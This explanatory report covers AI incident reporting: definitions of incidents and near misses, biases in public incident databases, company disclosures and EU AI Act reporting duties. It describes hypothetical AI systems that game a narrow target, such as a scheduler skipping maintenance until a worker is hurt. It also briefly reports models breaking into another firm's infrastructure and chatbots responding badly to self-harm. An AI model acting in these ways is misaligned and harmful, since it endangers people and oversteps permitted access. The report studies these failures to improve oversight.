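# AI incident reporting in industry, logistics and city government, and what it misses

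## What an AI incident is and how it comes to be recorded

AI incident reporting is the practice of recording events in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system caused harm, or nearly did, so that the people who build and use such systems can avoid a repeat. The usual model is aviation, where investigators work out the causes of each incident and pass their findings back to designers. Aviation has a known fleet, identifiable operators and mandatory reports. *A simple classification of AI incident trajectories* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that those conditions do not exist for AI. Instead, there are a handful of public collections of incidents, filled mostly from news reports, and a few laws that require some companies to report some kinds of harm. The collections and the laws both depend on somebody noticing that an AI system played a part.

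*Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026), written on behalf of the European Trade Union Confederation, describes a hypothetical near miss in a warehouse. A forklift has an AI system that is meant to detect people and brake if a collision looks imminent. A worker steps out from behind a stack of boxes, the system does not recognise them as a person, and the driver brakes by hand and stops just short. The forklift gives no warning and keeps no record that would show whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system itself was at fault.

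This might never be recognized as a failure of AI. The driver knows that the brake did not engage. The shift manager may hear of a close call and record it as one. A technician may test the sensors, find them working and send the forklift back to the floor. Neither the firm that trained the recognition model nor a warehouse across town that runs the same vehicle has any reason to hear about it.

### AI inside pumps, vehicles and benefit offices

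AI in a water plant or a benefits office is harder to see than a chatbot, whose users open it on purpose, read its answers directly and can post a screenshot of a bad one. Nine security agencies from seven countries described the industrial kind in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Operational technology is the equipment that controls physical processes, from wastewater treatment to traffic flow. Some of the small controllers that run a single machine now contain pre-trained models that balance loads or spot anomalies. At higher levels, models monitor a whole production line for early signs of trouble, or predict which equipment across a site will need repair. Most of this is predictive machine learning. Large language models, the kind behind chatbots,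 are used mainly in business offices.

The owner of such a plant has often bought the AI as part of another product. Some control devices now come with AI built in. CISA advises owners to demand that vendors state which AI features a product contains and where its models run, which suggests that buyers do not always know.

Residents know even less. In NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, a survey of 3,513 UK adults in late 2024, 93% had heard of driverless cars and 61% of large language models, but only 18% knew of AI in welfare assessments. The question was about the technology in general. Someone who has never heard of such systems is unlikely to suspect that one was involved when a claim is refused.

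Failures of embedded AI tend to look like failures that happened before AI existed. A badly timed signal plan causes a traffic jam, and a wrong score leads to a refusal letter. CISA lists drift, the loss of accuracy as conditions move away from a model's training data, as one of the risks. The effects it lists include lost productivity and equipment that is less often available, both of which a worn valve can also cause.

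Several firms are usually involved in one of these systems. The EU's AI Act names two of the parties, the provider and the deployer, and the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator, lists the Act's definitions. The provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system in its own work, as a city, port or factory does. Often there is also an integrator, a firm that builds another company's model or AI component into a machine, control system or service. In the forklift example, a camera company might have trained the recognition model, a vehicle maker fitted it and a logistics company put it to work. The camera company's name may not appear anywhere on the vehicle. The vehicle maker is the integrator, and it may also be the provider under the Act if it sells the braking system under its own name.

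Research on incidents can also leave out component makers. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 AI incidents with the risk disclosures of companies that file with the US securities regulator, and links each incident only to the system's provider and deployer. Counting component makers as well did not change the results, but a sample of such companies excludes private firms, and many integrators are private.

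### Incident, hazard and near miss

There is no agreed definition of an AI incident, and two of the best-known definitions can classify the same event differently. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) sets out the definition of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that runs a public monitor of AI incidents. The other definition is from the AI Incident Database, a public collection whose editors' rules appear in the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026).

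| | OECD (Perset and Aranda) | AI Incident Database (Atherton and McGregor) |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | An event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm | An alleged harm or near harm event to people, property or the environment, with an AI system implicated |
| Harms that count | Harm to health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights or of legal protections for fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; harm to property, communities or the environment | Physical, psychological, financial and reputational harm; interference with civil liberties; institutional, political and environmental harm |
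| Harm that has not happened | A hazard, if the event could plausibly lead to an incident | An issue, unless the event qualifies as near harm |
| Near miss | A hazard | An incident, if something outside the system prevented the harm |

A near miss is a failure that could have caused harm but did not, because of luck or because someone stepped in. The forklift case was a near miss. The worker was unhurt, so under the OECD's wording it was a hazard rather than an incident, and Perset and Aranda explicitly class near misses as hazards. Atherton and McGregor describe almost the same case, in which a robot behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power. They count it as near harm, and therefore as an incident, because the intervention came from outside the system. If the robot had detected its own abnormal movement and shut itself down, the database would usually leave the event out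 because a built-in safeguard had worked. The OECD's definition of a hazard has no such exception.

The same near-collision is therefore an incident in the database and a hazard in the OECD's monitor. If a backup sensor had stopped the forklift instead of the driver, the database would probably not count it at all. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) also counts near misses as incidents, along with harm events. The OECD's monitor does keep hazards and lets users display them, so the forklift case can still appear there, but the two collections' incident totals measure different things. EU law adds a narrower category, the serious incident, for the reports it requires.

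Under both definitions, AI can play a fairly small part in the harm. The OECD accepts an indirect contribution. Atherton and McGregor ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system's action, output or omission. They list a failed detection among the ways a system can be implicated, so the braking system qualifies even though it did nothing.

### Alignment failure and breakdown

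The forklift's braking system failed at its task, but a system can also do its task well when the task turns out to be the wrong one. This could happen with a system that optimises maintenance schedules, which CISA mentions as a use for language models and AI agents in critical infrastructure.

Suppose a parcel depot gives an AI scheduler a target of 10,000 parcels a shift. Stopping the main conveyor for maintenance reduces output by 400 parcels. The scheduler has no separate goal for maintenance, so it postpones the stop to the next shift, and then postpones it again. The depot meets its target for five months. Then a dry bearing seizes, the belt tears and a worker is injured.

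When a scheduler skips conveyor maintenance to move more parcels, that is an alignment failure, because the system competently pursues something other than what its operators intended. They also wanted the conveyor to be running next year, but the target they set counted only parcels. In a breakdown, by contrast, the system stops working as designed. The same scheduler might lose its data feed and send two lorries to one loading bay. That breakdown leaves an error message, or at least a complaint from a driver. The skipped maintenance leaves five months of good figures, followed by an accident that staff will record in the repair log as a bearing failure.

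Both definitions of an incident can include the scheduler. The OECD's phrase "development, use or malfunction" covers a system that harms people while working as built. Atherton and McGregor use "failure" for harmful behaviour that runs contrary to the intended task or to reasonable expectations. That label covers both the double-booked loading bay and the skipped maintenance, and neither definition distinguishes between them.

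Sometimes they cannot be told apart from the outward event either. Suppose the forklift's software adjusts its own sensitivity, and every unnecessary stop counts against it because stops slow the warehouse down. It might learn to brake only when its confidence is very high. The missed worker would then result from an objective that discouraged stopping too strongly, but the driver would see the same thing as when a lens is dirty. Telling the two apart takes a record of what the system detected and what it was optimising, and the vehicle in Ståhl and Romani's scenario does not record both.

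### The reporting funnel

According to Mengesha and colleagues, an event must pass six filters to appear in a public database.

The first is detection, which requires harm that somebody can notice. The forklift driver notices at once. At the parcel depot, nobody can notice a problem until the bearing fails. A claimant who is refused a benefit because of a wrong score sees the refusal but not the error.

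Next, someone has to recognize that the harm was a failure of AI. This is the weakest step for embedded systems, because the people affected may not know that any AI is present. Even those who do know may be unable to trace the fault. CISA warns that a model whose decisions are hard to explain is also hard to troubleshoot.

Someone or something then has to create a record, and the record has to survive. CISA recommends logging AI decisions under an identity distinct from ordinary machine and user accounts. Otherwise, a log may show that a valve closed at 3.14 a.m. but not whether a timer, an operator or a model closed it.

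The fourth filter is disclosure, where the record must reach someone willing to report it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that developers and deployers can collect comprehensive data on their own systems, but outsiders cannot analyse what stays in internal files. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025), a study of Indian telecoms regulation, cites organisational hesitancy and a lack of incentives as barriers to open reporting. It also links voluntary, general-purpose repositories to underreporting in critical infrastructure.

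Fifth, a database has to capture the report. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor starts from news events already tagged with AI concepts and probably holds only a subset of incidents and hazards worldwide. It would miss a local story headed "Worker hurt by forklift" that never mentions AI. Reliance on the press also skews the collections towards large, English-speaking companies, as *Whose Risks Count?* notes of its own data.

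Finally, the report must be within scope, meaning that it fits the database's definition of an incident. The AI Incident Database leaves out routine downtime and ordinary inconvenience unless a source documents a meaningful consequence, so it might exclude an hour's stoppage at a pumping station. The OECD could count the same stoppage as an incident because it lists disruption of critical infrastructure as a harm in its own right.

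Workplaces often record an event before anyone attributes it to an AI system. An accident book entry may read "forklift, near miss, no injury" for years, and a search for AI failures will not find it.

Mengesha and colleagues also sort incidents by how likely they are to be recorded. They rate inclusion as likely for harm that is sudden, dramatic, new and clearly caused by AI, especially if it affects consumers and the victim is well resourced, vocal and English-speaking. Their examples are an American chatbot whose shocking output goes viral and a fatal autonomous vehicle crash that a regulator investigates. They give a moderate rating to cases of algorithmic bias that surface through lawsuits. They give a low rating to slow, diffuse harm that is hard to attribute, in places where institutions keep few records and have reasons to stay quiet. Their hypothetical example is a credit-scoring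 model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises certain postcodes until its owner replaces it, without anyone having identified the pattern.

These ratings are judgements, and none of the examples comes from a factory or a depot. The scheduler shares most of the traits on the low list, but if a torn conveyor injures a worker, there may at least be an official accident report.

### A worked example

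Mengesha and colleagues write that the biases at the different stages "compound multiplicatively" but give no probabilities. The figures below are invented to illustrate how this compounding affects two failures that happen equally often.

| Step | Chatbot scandal | Industrial failure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.5 |
| Attribution | 0.95 | 0.30 | 3.2 |
| Recording | 0.90 | 0.70 | 1.3 |
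| Disclosure | 0.60 | 0.20 | 3.0 |
| Capture | 0.70 | 0.50 | 1.4 |
| Scope | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.1 |
| All six multiplied | about 0.31 | about 0.011 | about 27 |

Each figure applies only to events that passed the previous step. The 0.30 for attribution means that people recognise AI as the cause in 30% of detected industrial failures, not 30% of all industrial failures. Filling the table with shares of all failures would count the early losses again at every later step.

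Out of 1,000 events of each kind, 307 chatbot scandals and 11 industrial failures reach the database. A reader who took the entries at face value would conclude that chatbots fail 27 times as often as industrial systems, although the example assumes equal numbers of both events. Working out how often each system fails per use would also require a measure of how much it is used. The rates for the two kinds of event don't differ by much more than a factor of three at any single step in the table.

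The result is sensitive to the guesses. If each of the first five industrial figures were a fifth higher, the gap would shrink from 27-fold to about 11-fold. The table is more useful for comparing remedies. If the database caught every disclosed industrial failure (capture at 1.0), the count would rise from 11 to 23. Raising attribution to the chatbot's level would bring the count to 36, and matching the chatbot on both attribution and disclosure would bring it to 108.

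## What the public incident repositories contain

Most research on AI incidents draws on three public collections: the AI Incident Database, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, and AIAAIC. A fourth, the MIT AI Incident Tracker, relabels the AI Incident Database's records. All four start from press reports but differ in who or what selects the stories. That difference governs the last two steps of the reporting funnel, capture and scope.

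### How a news story becomes an entry

The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, counted 5,866 submissions to it. Of these, 123 named contributors sent 4,932, an average of about 40 each, and an unknown number of anonymous contributors sent the rest. Most contributors send in articles they happen upon, though some set up keyword alerts or use translation software to search foreign news. Human editors then sort the submissions into distinct incidents. For a warehouse accident to enter the database, a journalist has to write about it and one of a fairly small group of people has to see the article and submit it.

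The OECD's monitor uses software instead. A commercial service, Event Registry, processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups articles about the same story into events. The OECD retrieves only the events tagged with AI concepts such as machine learning or facial recognition, about 1,000 a day. A small language model discards those that seem unrelated to any incident or hazard, and a larger one sorts the rest. The models then classify each article separately, and the event takes the label most of its articles received, so an event first labelled an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles describe only a hazard. The OECD's page gives the average number of entries that remain as about 10 a day in one place and about 30 in another.

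A language model also fills in each entry's country, industry, severity and affected groups, using three articles from high-ranking outlets. For a port accident, the model therefore chooses the industry label without input from anyone at the port.

AIAAIC stands for AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies, and its curators compile the entries by hand. Each record names the system, its purpose, its developer and its deployer (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026, *When AI Fails, What's Next?*). The scope is wide enough to include smog from the gas turbines at an xAI data centre, an entry that Agarwal and Nene (2025) objected to in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* because no AI application had caused the smog. This breadth may help with embedded systems, though, because a curator who accepts "algorithmic"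 and "automation" cases can list a faulty benefit-scoring rule without first establishing that it used machine learning.

The MIT tracker takes all its incidents from the AI Incident Database. A language-model pipeline reads the database's reports and labels them by risk, cause, type of harm and severity. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, the team has spot-checked the labels but has not completed a systematic validation. The AI Incident Database acknowledges that the tool still misclassifies some incidents.

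| Repository | Who or what selects the entries | Latest count |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Volunteers submit, human editors decide | 1,460 incidents (spring 2026) |
| OECD monitor | Language models sort news clusters | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards (spring 2026) |
| AIAAIC | Curators | 1,478 entries (in Popchanovska and colleagues' 2026 dataset) |
| MIT tracker | Software relabels AI Incident Database records | 1,600 incidents |

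The AI Incident Database had 759 incidents in September 2024, according to Agarwal and Nene, and had almost doubled in size in under two years. The OECD's total is much larger, partly because of how its software counts incidents.

### One event, several entries

The OECD's software collects articles on an event for four days. The OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to become a separate event. Four days is short for accidents that return to the news with a lawsuit or an inquiry. *Whose Risks Count?*, the comparison of AI incidents with company filings, reports a median delay of 117 days between the start of the harm and the date in the database, for incidents with both dates known.

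Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for US cases in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 entries for 2025, but three individual cases were left after they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem.

The AI Incident Database can have the opposite problem. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Editors could treat the whole scandal as one incident or count the harm to each family separately, and even its start date is unclear. The database has several separate entries for crashes involving the same models of autonomous vehicle. A scoring system that wrongs thousands of people over several years can therefore count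 as fewer incidents than a car that crashes five times. This lowers the apparent share of incidents involving government systems, even without underreporting.

Studies that pool the repositories have the same problems. Popchanovska and colleagues took 9,705 entries (7,027 from the OECD, 1,478 from AIAAIC and 1,200 from the AI Incident Database) and used one news article for each. They did not remove duplicates across repositories, so an event that appeared in all three could count three times. Their percentages therefore give extra weight to widely covered events.

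*Whose Risks Count?* used the same three sources but merged matching records and screened the OECD's entries for actual harm. This left 9,001 incidents between 2016 and September 2026. Of these, 6,129 appeared only in the OECD's monitor. That is a third fewer than the 9,218 incidents the monitor had listed that spring, partly because the other two repositories also held some of them.

Even after duplicates are removed, a pooled dataset comes mostly from the OECD's news feed. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a deduplicated set of 1,331 incidents involving children, of which 1,143 came from the OECD, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database.

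### Factories, transport, utilities and government

It is hard to tell what share of these incidents comes from factories, freight or public offices, first because some records have no field for sector. In January 2025 Agarwal and Nene, who work on telecommunications and defence technology in India, compared the basic fields of two repositories. AIAAIC had fields for country and sector, and the AI Incident Database had neither. Neither repository recorded the system's version or the incident's severity or cause. Agarwal and Nene proposed a common format with all these fields, and a set of infrastructure categories that included voltage fluctuations, faulty smart meters and missed maintenance alerts. The MIT tracker has since added severity and cause for the AI Incident Database's records, but software assigns its labels from press reports.

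For part of its collection, the AI Incident Database does have sector labels. Annotators applied a scheme from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and by September 2024 they had covered 214 of more than 750 incidents, according to Paeth and colleagues. The AI Incident Database publishes counts from this scheme, including these:

| Sector of deployment | Incidents |
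|---|---|
| Information and communication | 82 |
| Arts, entertainment and recreation | 35 |
| Transportation and storage | 28 |
| Wholesale and retail trade | 20 |
| Law enforcement | 16 |
| Education | 15 |
| Health and social work | 15 |
| Public administration | 13 |
| Administrative and support services | 11 |

Transportation and storage, the heading closest to logistics, has about a third as many incidents as information and communication, and public administration has about a sixth. These counts don't give a reliable percentage for either sector, because they add up to 235, more than the 214 incidents annotated in 2024. Either some incidents fall under two headings or the annotators have labelled more since. The balance between sectors also depends on which incidents they labelled. In an older set of annotations, the AI Incident Database lists 26 incidents in information and communication,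 13 in transportation and storage, and 12 in public administration and defence, so government has almost half as many as information and communication.

The older annotations also mark harm to critical infrastructure. The AI Incident Database lists ten incidents for transportation, four for healthcare, two each for communications and government facilities, and one for financial services, but lists none for energy or water.

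The OECD's monitor labels every entry by industry, and *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?* (Ledford, 2025) used those labels to study workers. Ledford searched for US entries from January 2023 to August 2024 that listed workers as an affected group, and found 600, with 6,744 news reports between them. The monitor marked 35% of these as future threats, compared with 25% of all its entries. The proportion was 28% in mobility and autonomous vehicles, 50% in logistics, wholesale and retail, and 63% in government, security and defence. A count of "logistics incidents affecting workers" from this source would therefore be twice the number of reported harms, because half the entries are about harm that might come.

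In energy, raw materials and utilities, the monitor listed relatively many future threats but hardly any entries that affected workers. Ledford asks how policymakers should interpret this combination. Manufacturing is not among the industries Ledford names, and a factory accident might be filed under "robots, sensors, IT hardware" or under the product the factory makes. The heading for workers is also very broad, covering software engineers under pressure to build AI systems as well as actors whose strike over generative AI received heavy press coverage in 2023. Ledford suspects that the monitor overrepresents entertainment for this reason.

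The AI Incident Database had no filter for workers, so Ledford searched the text of its news reports for terms such as "hiring", "scheduling" and "worker death" and read the results. Ledford found that 57 of the 721 incidents (8%) concerned the effects of AI at work. The tasks included warehouse operations, assembly, recruitment and journalism. Examples include flight cancellations at Southwest Airlines and delays at a Tesla factory, which Ledford links to automated staffing decisions. A keyword search misses incidents whose coverage used other words, so 57 is a minimum.

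Most incidents in the repositories are quite different. About half of those in the MIT tracker involve systems that generate video, voice or images, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative. In the merged data of *Whose Risks Count?*, malicious use accounts for 43% of the 9,001 incidents, while failures and limitations of AI systems account for 13%. A braking system's failure to detect a pedestrian belongs in the second group. An OECD working paper, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, sorts the monitor's contents into 14 themes, and its abstract lists synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health.

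Public bodies appear in the repositories when the story is striking enough. In one case in Jiao and colleagues' data, an AI weapons detector at a school near Baltimore flagged a student's bag of crisps as a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. The fault was an ordinary false alarm. A false alarm that sent a maintenance crew to the wrong pump would be unlikely to make the news.

Breakdowns by country have similar problems. The OECD's monitor records a country for each entry, but it offers no bulk download. Mengesha and colleagues had to fetch results in batches of up to 100, and Ledford had to set the filters by hand, one industry at a time. Differences between countries in these results would also reflect differences in their press coverage. The monitor includes stories in languages other than English, and one of the worked examples in *Whose Risks Count?* relies on articles in Greek.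 But language can still distort the analysis of the stories that are included. Popchanovska and colleagues used a second model to check 375 statements that their software had extracted from 100 articles. The second model classified 87% of them as faithful to the source, and the errors were concentrated in articles that were not in English.

### What companies add to the record

Company reports could in principle fill some of these gaps, because firms know about failures that never reach the press. *Whose Risks Count?* tests one kind of report, the filings that companies must make to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The paper uses language models to sort both the incidents and the filings into 24 types of risk, with samples checked by hand. It then looks at whether a company had warned of the relevant type of risk before the incident, and whether it did so in its next filing.

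Of the 9,001 incidents, 2,230 involved a company registered with the SEC, and in 1,901 of those the company had filings from both before and after the incident. For half of the 1,901, no filing from either before or after the incident mentioned the type of risk involved. Companies themselves reported just 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%.

The results by company role matter most for industrial AI. Companies had warned of the risk type in advance for 58% of incidents where they provided the system, but only 24% where they had only deployed it. Warehouse operators and factories are often only deployers. Amazon had the relevant risk type in its filings for 8 of its 150 incidents and Apple for 12 of its 72, and these include injuries to workers. The paper suggests that one injury is too small to matter to investors in a company of that size. This is reasonable, since the law requires companies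 to disclose what investors would consider important.

The 50% match rate overstates disclosure, because a general sentence about flawed algorithms counted as a match, as did some warnings about the wrong machine. For example, Tesla's poorly performing factory robots counted as disclosed because its filings warned of failures in its vehicles. A check of 94 matched incidents found about five mismatches of this sort. The study also provides little evidence about ordinary manufacturers, since five technology and car companies account for 76% of the 1,901 incidents. It doesn't cover city traffic departments, which don't file annual reports with the SEC.

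Popchanovska and colleagues met the same limit when they searched news coverage for responses to incidents. They classified responses for 6,893 of the 9,705 entries. Such a search finds lawsuits, regulators' orders and public apologies, but it usually misses retraining a model or changing how staff monitor it, because the documents stay inside the company. If a vehicle maker quietly corrected a forklift's detection software after a near miss, neither the failure nor the fix would appear in the news.

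### Why a small share proves little

The number of entries from a sector is the product of exposure (the amount of use in which harm could occur), the rate of failure per unit of exposure, and the fraction of failures that somebody records. Low counts for utilities or public administration therefore do not show that these sectors are safe, or that their failures go unreported. Each set of invented figures below produces 40 entries.

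| Warehouse vehicles with AI braking | Hours of use (millions) | Failures per million hours | Fraction recorded | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, safe, fully reported | 40 | 1 | 100% | 40 |
| Common, less safe, mostly unreported | 40 | 10 | 10% | 40 |
| Rare, less safe, fully reported | 4 | 10 | 100% | 40 |

The second row describes 400 failures and the other two describe 40. Someone with only the repository's total could not tell them apart.

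A share is harder still to interpret, because it also depends on how many other incidents are added. Suppose logistics contributes 40 of the 1,000 incidents that a repository adds in one year, and 40 of 2,000 the next year because deepfake scams have multiplied. Its share falls from 4% to 2% even though the number of logistics incidents has not changed. The MIT AI Risk Initiative notes that the proportion of incidents its tracker attributes to a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025, and something similar may explain that fall. Systems may have become more reliable, but the surge in synthetic images and voices would have lowered the proportion anyway.

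Mengesha and colleagues show that the number of incident entries can rise while the estimated rate of bad responses falls. In their study of chatbots and self-harm, matching entries rose from 2 in 2024 to 12 in 2025 in the AI Incident Database, and from 8 to 77 in the OECD's monitor before they removed duplicates. They then estimated exposure from OpenAI's figures on how often users showed signs of suicidal planning and how its models responded. They estimate that US users had about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and that chatbots responded badly in 2.4 million of them, or 60%. In 2025, there were about 12 million such conversations, with bad responses in 4 million, or 33%.

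These rough figures assume that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT, and the paper gives them medium confidence. For most kinds of AI harm, even rough estimates are impossible because nobody publishes how many people use a system or how many decisions it makes. The paper recommends giving no estimate when the range would span more than a factor of 100.

The counts are still useful. Mengesha and colleagues argue that, because so much goes unreported, even a database with some duplicates probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm. They also point out that comparing the same source across two periods cancels out a stable bias, so a trend is more reliable than the individual estimates behind it. But growing press interest in AI would change that bias. The method also doesn't help compare water companies with chatbots, because the press covers the two so differently.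 Overlaps between repositories can be used to estimate how many incidents they all miss, but repositories that draw on the same newspapers are likely to miss the same incidents.

### What the repositories were built for

The people who run these collections can fairly reply to much of this criticism that a repository meant to prevent repeat incidents doesn't need a representative sample. One well-documented failure of a forklift's braking system can warn other buyers, whether such failures are rare or common. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, recalls starting the AI Incident Database in 2018 because companies kept repeating each other's mistakes and, unlike the aviation industry, had no "collective memory" of them. Paeth and colleagues likewise describe the goal as making similar incidents less likely to recur.

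The editors have a category for repeated incidents, which Paeth and colleagues describe. A "variant" has the same causes, similar harms and the same AI system as an incident already in the database. Calculating a failure rate requires a record of every variant, even though an engineer has little need for a full write-up of each.

This modest purpose is not the only one claimed for the repositories, however. McGregor also calls the database "the world's standard measure of AI harms in the real world", and the OECD intends its monitor to inform policy. Both are in effect encouraging people to use the totals to decide which sectors need attention.

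Companies and governments were also meant to contribute their own incident data to the database, but after eight years this has not happened in the way McGregor hoped. Part of the reason, according to McGregor, is that a company that writes a careful account of how its product hurt someone may have to hand it to the injured person's lawyers. Many companies collect complaints and bug reports instead, without calling them incidents.

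Press reports are a poor substitute for such records when the aim is to prevent further incidents. The operator of another warehouse with the same forklift would want to know which braking system failed, which software version it was running and why it failed to detect the worker. When Agarwal and Nene compared the basic records in January 2025, the AI Incident Database had no field for any of these details, and AIAAIC had a field only for the system's name.

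## What EU law requires to be reported

A legal duty to report could reveal failures that newspapers never hear about, because it binds the companies and public bodies that build and run the systems. The EU's AI Act contains such a duty, and it covers some places where the repositories have few entries, including utilities, warehouses and benefit offices. But the duty can have no practical effect on the systems used there before 2 December 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and in force since 27 July 2026, postponed most of the rules for these systems.

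The reporting duty covers high-risk AI systems, which are subject to the Act's strictest requirements. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by the laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party conformity assessment. Under Article 6(2), a system is also high-risk if its use appears in Annex III. The law firm Arthur Cox lists the Annex III areas as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic practices.

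### The four outcomes

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four outcomes. The Omnibus left the definition alone, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows. The outcomes are:

- someone's death, or serious harm to someone's health
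- disruption of critical infrastructure that is both serious and irreversible
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

All four are harms that have already happened, so the forklift's near miss with a worker would not have counted as a serious incident, even if every part of the Act had applied that day.

The definition covers alignment failures more readily, because it includes an "incident" as well as a malfunction. A high-risk system that injures someone by optimising too narrowly for its target can therefore cause a serious incident without breaking down. It is harder to establish whether optimisation software counts as high-risk in the first place.

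### From deployer to provider to authority

Reporting usually starts with the deployer, because it is present when something goes wrong. Article 26(5) requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident to immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. In its autumn 2025 questionnaire, *Targeted stakeholder consultation on the Commissions guidance on incident reporting*, the European Commission interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the deployer can't reach the provider, it takes over the provider's duties.

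The provider then reports to the market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products on sale, in the country where the incident occurred. It must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. *Article 73*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also sets outer time limits, which run from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the serious incident.

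| What happened | Latest time for the report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

A widespread infringement is a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests across borders, for example when the same operator commits the same unlawful practice in at least three member states at once. A death must be reported even if the provider or deployer only suspects that the system caused it.

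The provider may send an incomplete report first and finish it later. It must also investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025), the draft guidance's examples of such alterations include replacing components that were directly involved, overwriting datasets and modifying log files. Article 73 places this restriction on the provider, but a warehouse technician who resets a vehicle's software the morning after an accident could destroy the same evidence.

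The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a report. It must also notify the Commission of every serious incident, whether or not it acts. If the incident concerns fundamental rights, it must inform the national bodies that protect those rights. Article 73 doesn't require anyone to publish the reports.

Suppose a warehouse uses software to assign tasks, and a worker goes into hospital with a back injury on 1 March 2028. On 10 March a manager notices that the software had given this worker the heaviest loads for weeks, because the worker had always finished them quickly. The warehouse should tell the software's provider by 11 March, and the provider's report is due by 25 March. These deadlines are counted from 10 March because the injury is a serious incident only if the software played a part in it, and the warehouse learned that it had on that day. An authority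 might still argue for an earlier deadline, counted from the day of the injury.

If no manager looks at the assignments, no reporting deadline starts. The injury is treated as an ordinary back injury, and the provider never hears about it. The legal duty can therefore help with disclosure, but the earlier steps in the reporting funnel, detection and attribution, still depend on someone at the warehouse being curious enough to check.

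### What the provider should find out for itself

Article 72 partly fills this gap. It requires providers of high-risk systems to carry out post-market monitoring, which the Act defines as all the activities by which a provider collects and reviews experience from the use of its products to see whether they need correcting. This monitoring can cover near misses, although providers do not have to report them to the authorities. For example, a provider that asked every warehouse for records of hard braking could discover a detection fault before anyone was hurt.

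How much providers will collect is still unclear. The original Act let the Commission impose a binding common template for the monitoring plan. The Omnibus removed that power and instead requires guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. The legislators wanted to let providers tailor monitoring to their own organisations. This is reasonable for a company that makes one unusual product, but it also means two forklift makers could record near misses in ways that nobody can compare.

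Firms further up the supply chain have weaker duties. A company that makes a recognition model for another company's vehicle is a supplier, not the provider of the high-risk system, and Article 73 doesn't require suppliers to report. Under Article 25(4), the supplier and the provider must agree in writing on the information, access and help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The Omnibus added fines for operators that breach this rule. Because the agreement is meant to help the provider comply, it doesn't by itself ensure that the supplier learns about an accident, even if a dozen other vehicle makers have bought the same model.

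### The largest general-purpose models

Article 55 creates a separate duty for companies that make general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. According to act legal, which quotes the provision, these companies must "keep track of, document and report" information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Commission has issued a separate reporting template for them and says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

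This duty has applied since August 2025, so it is the only part of the Act's incident reporting rules that already binds companies. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) notes that OpenAI informed the AI Office after its models broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. By late November the Commission was questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

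Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers little of the AI inside machines and control systems. A model that forecasts when a bearing will wear out, for example, takes far less computing power to train than the models the article covers.

The AI Office will also receive some reports about high-risk systems. The Omnibus gives it exclusive supervision of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with exceptions that include regulated products and critical infrastructure. An AI laboratory that sells a task-assignment product based on its own model will report serious incidents to the AI Office, while an independent software firm that builds the same kind of product on the same model will report to a national authority. The Commission should learn of incidents from both companies, since national authorities have to pass their reports on to it.

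### The Commission's draft guidance

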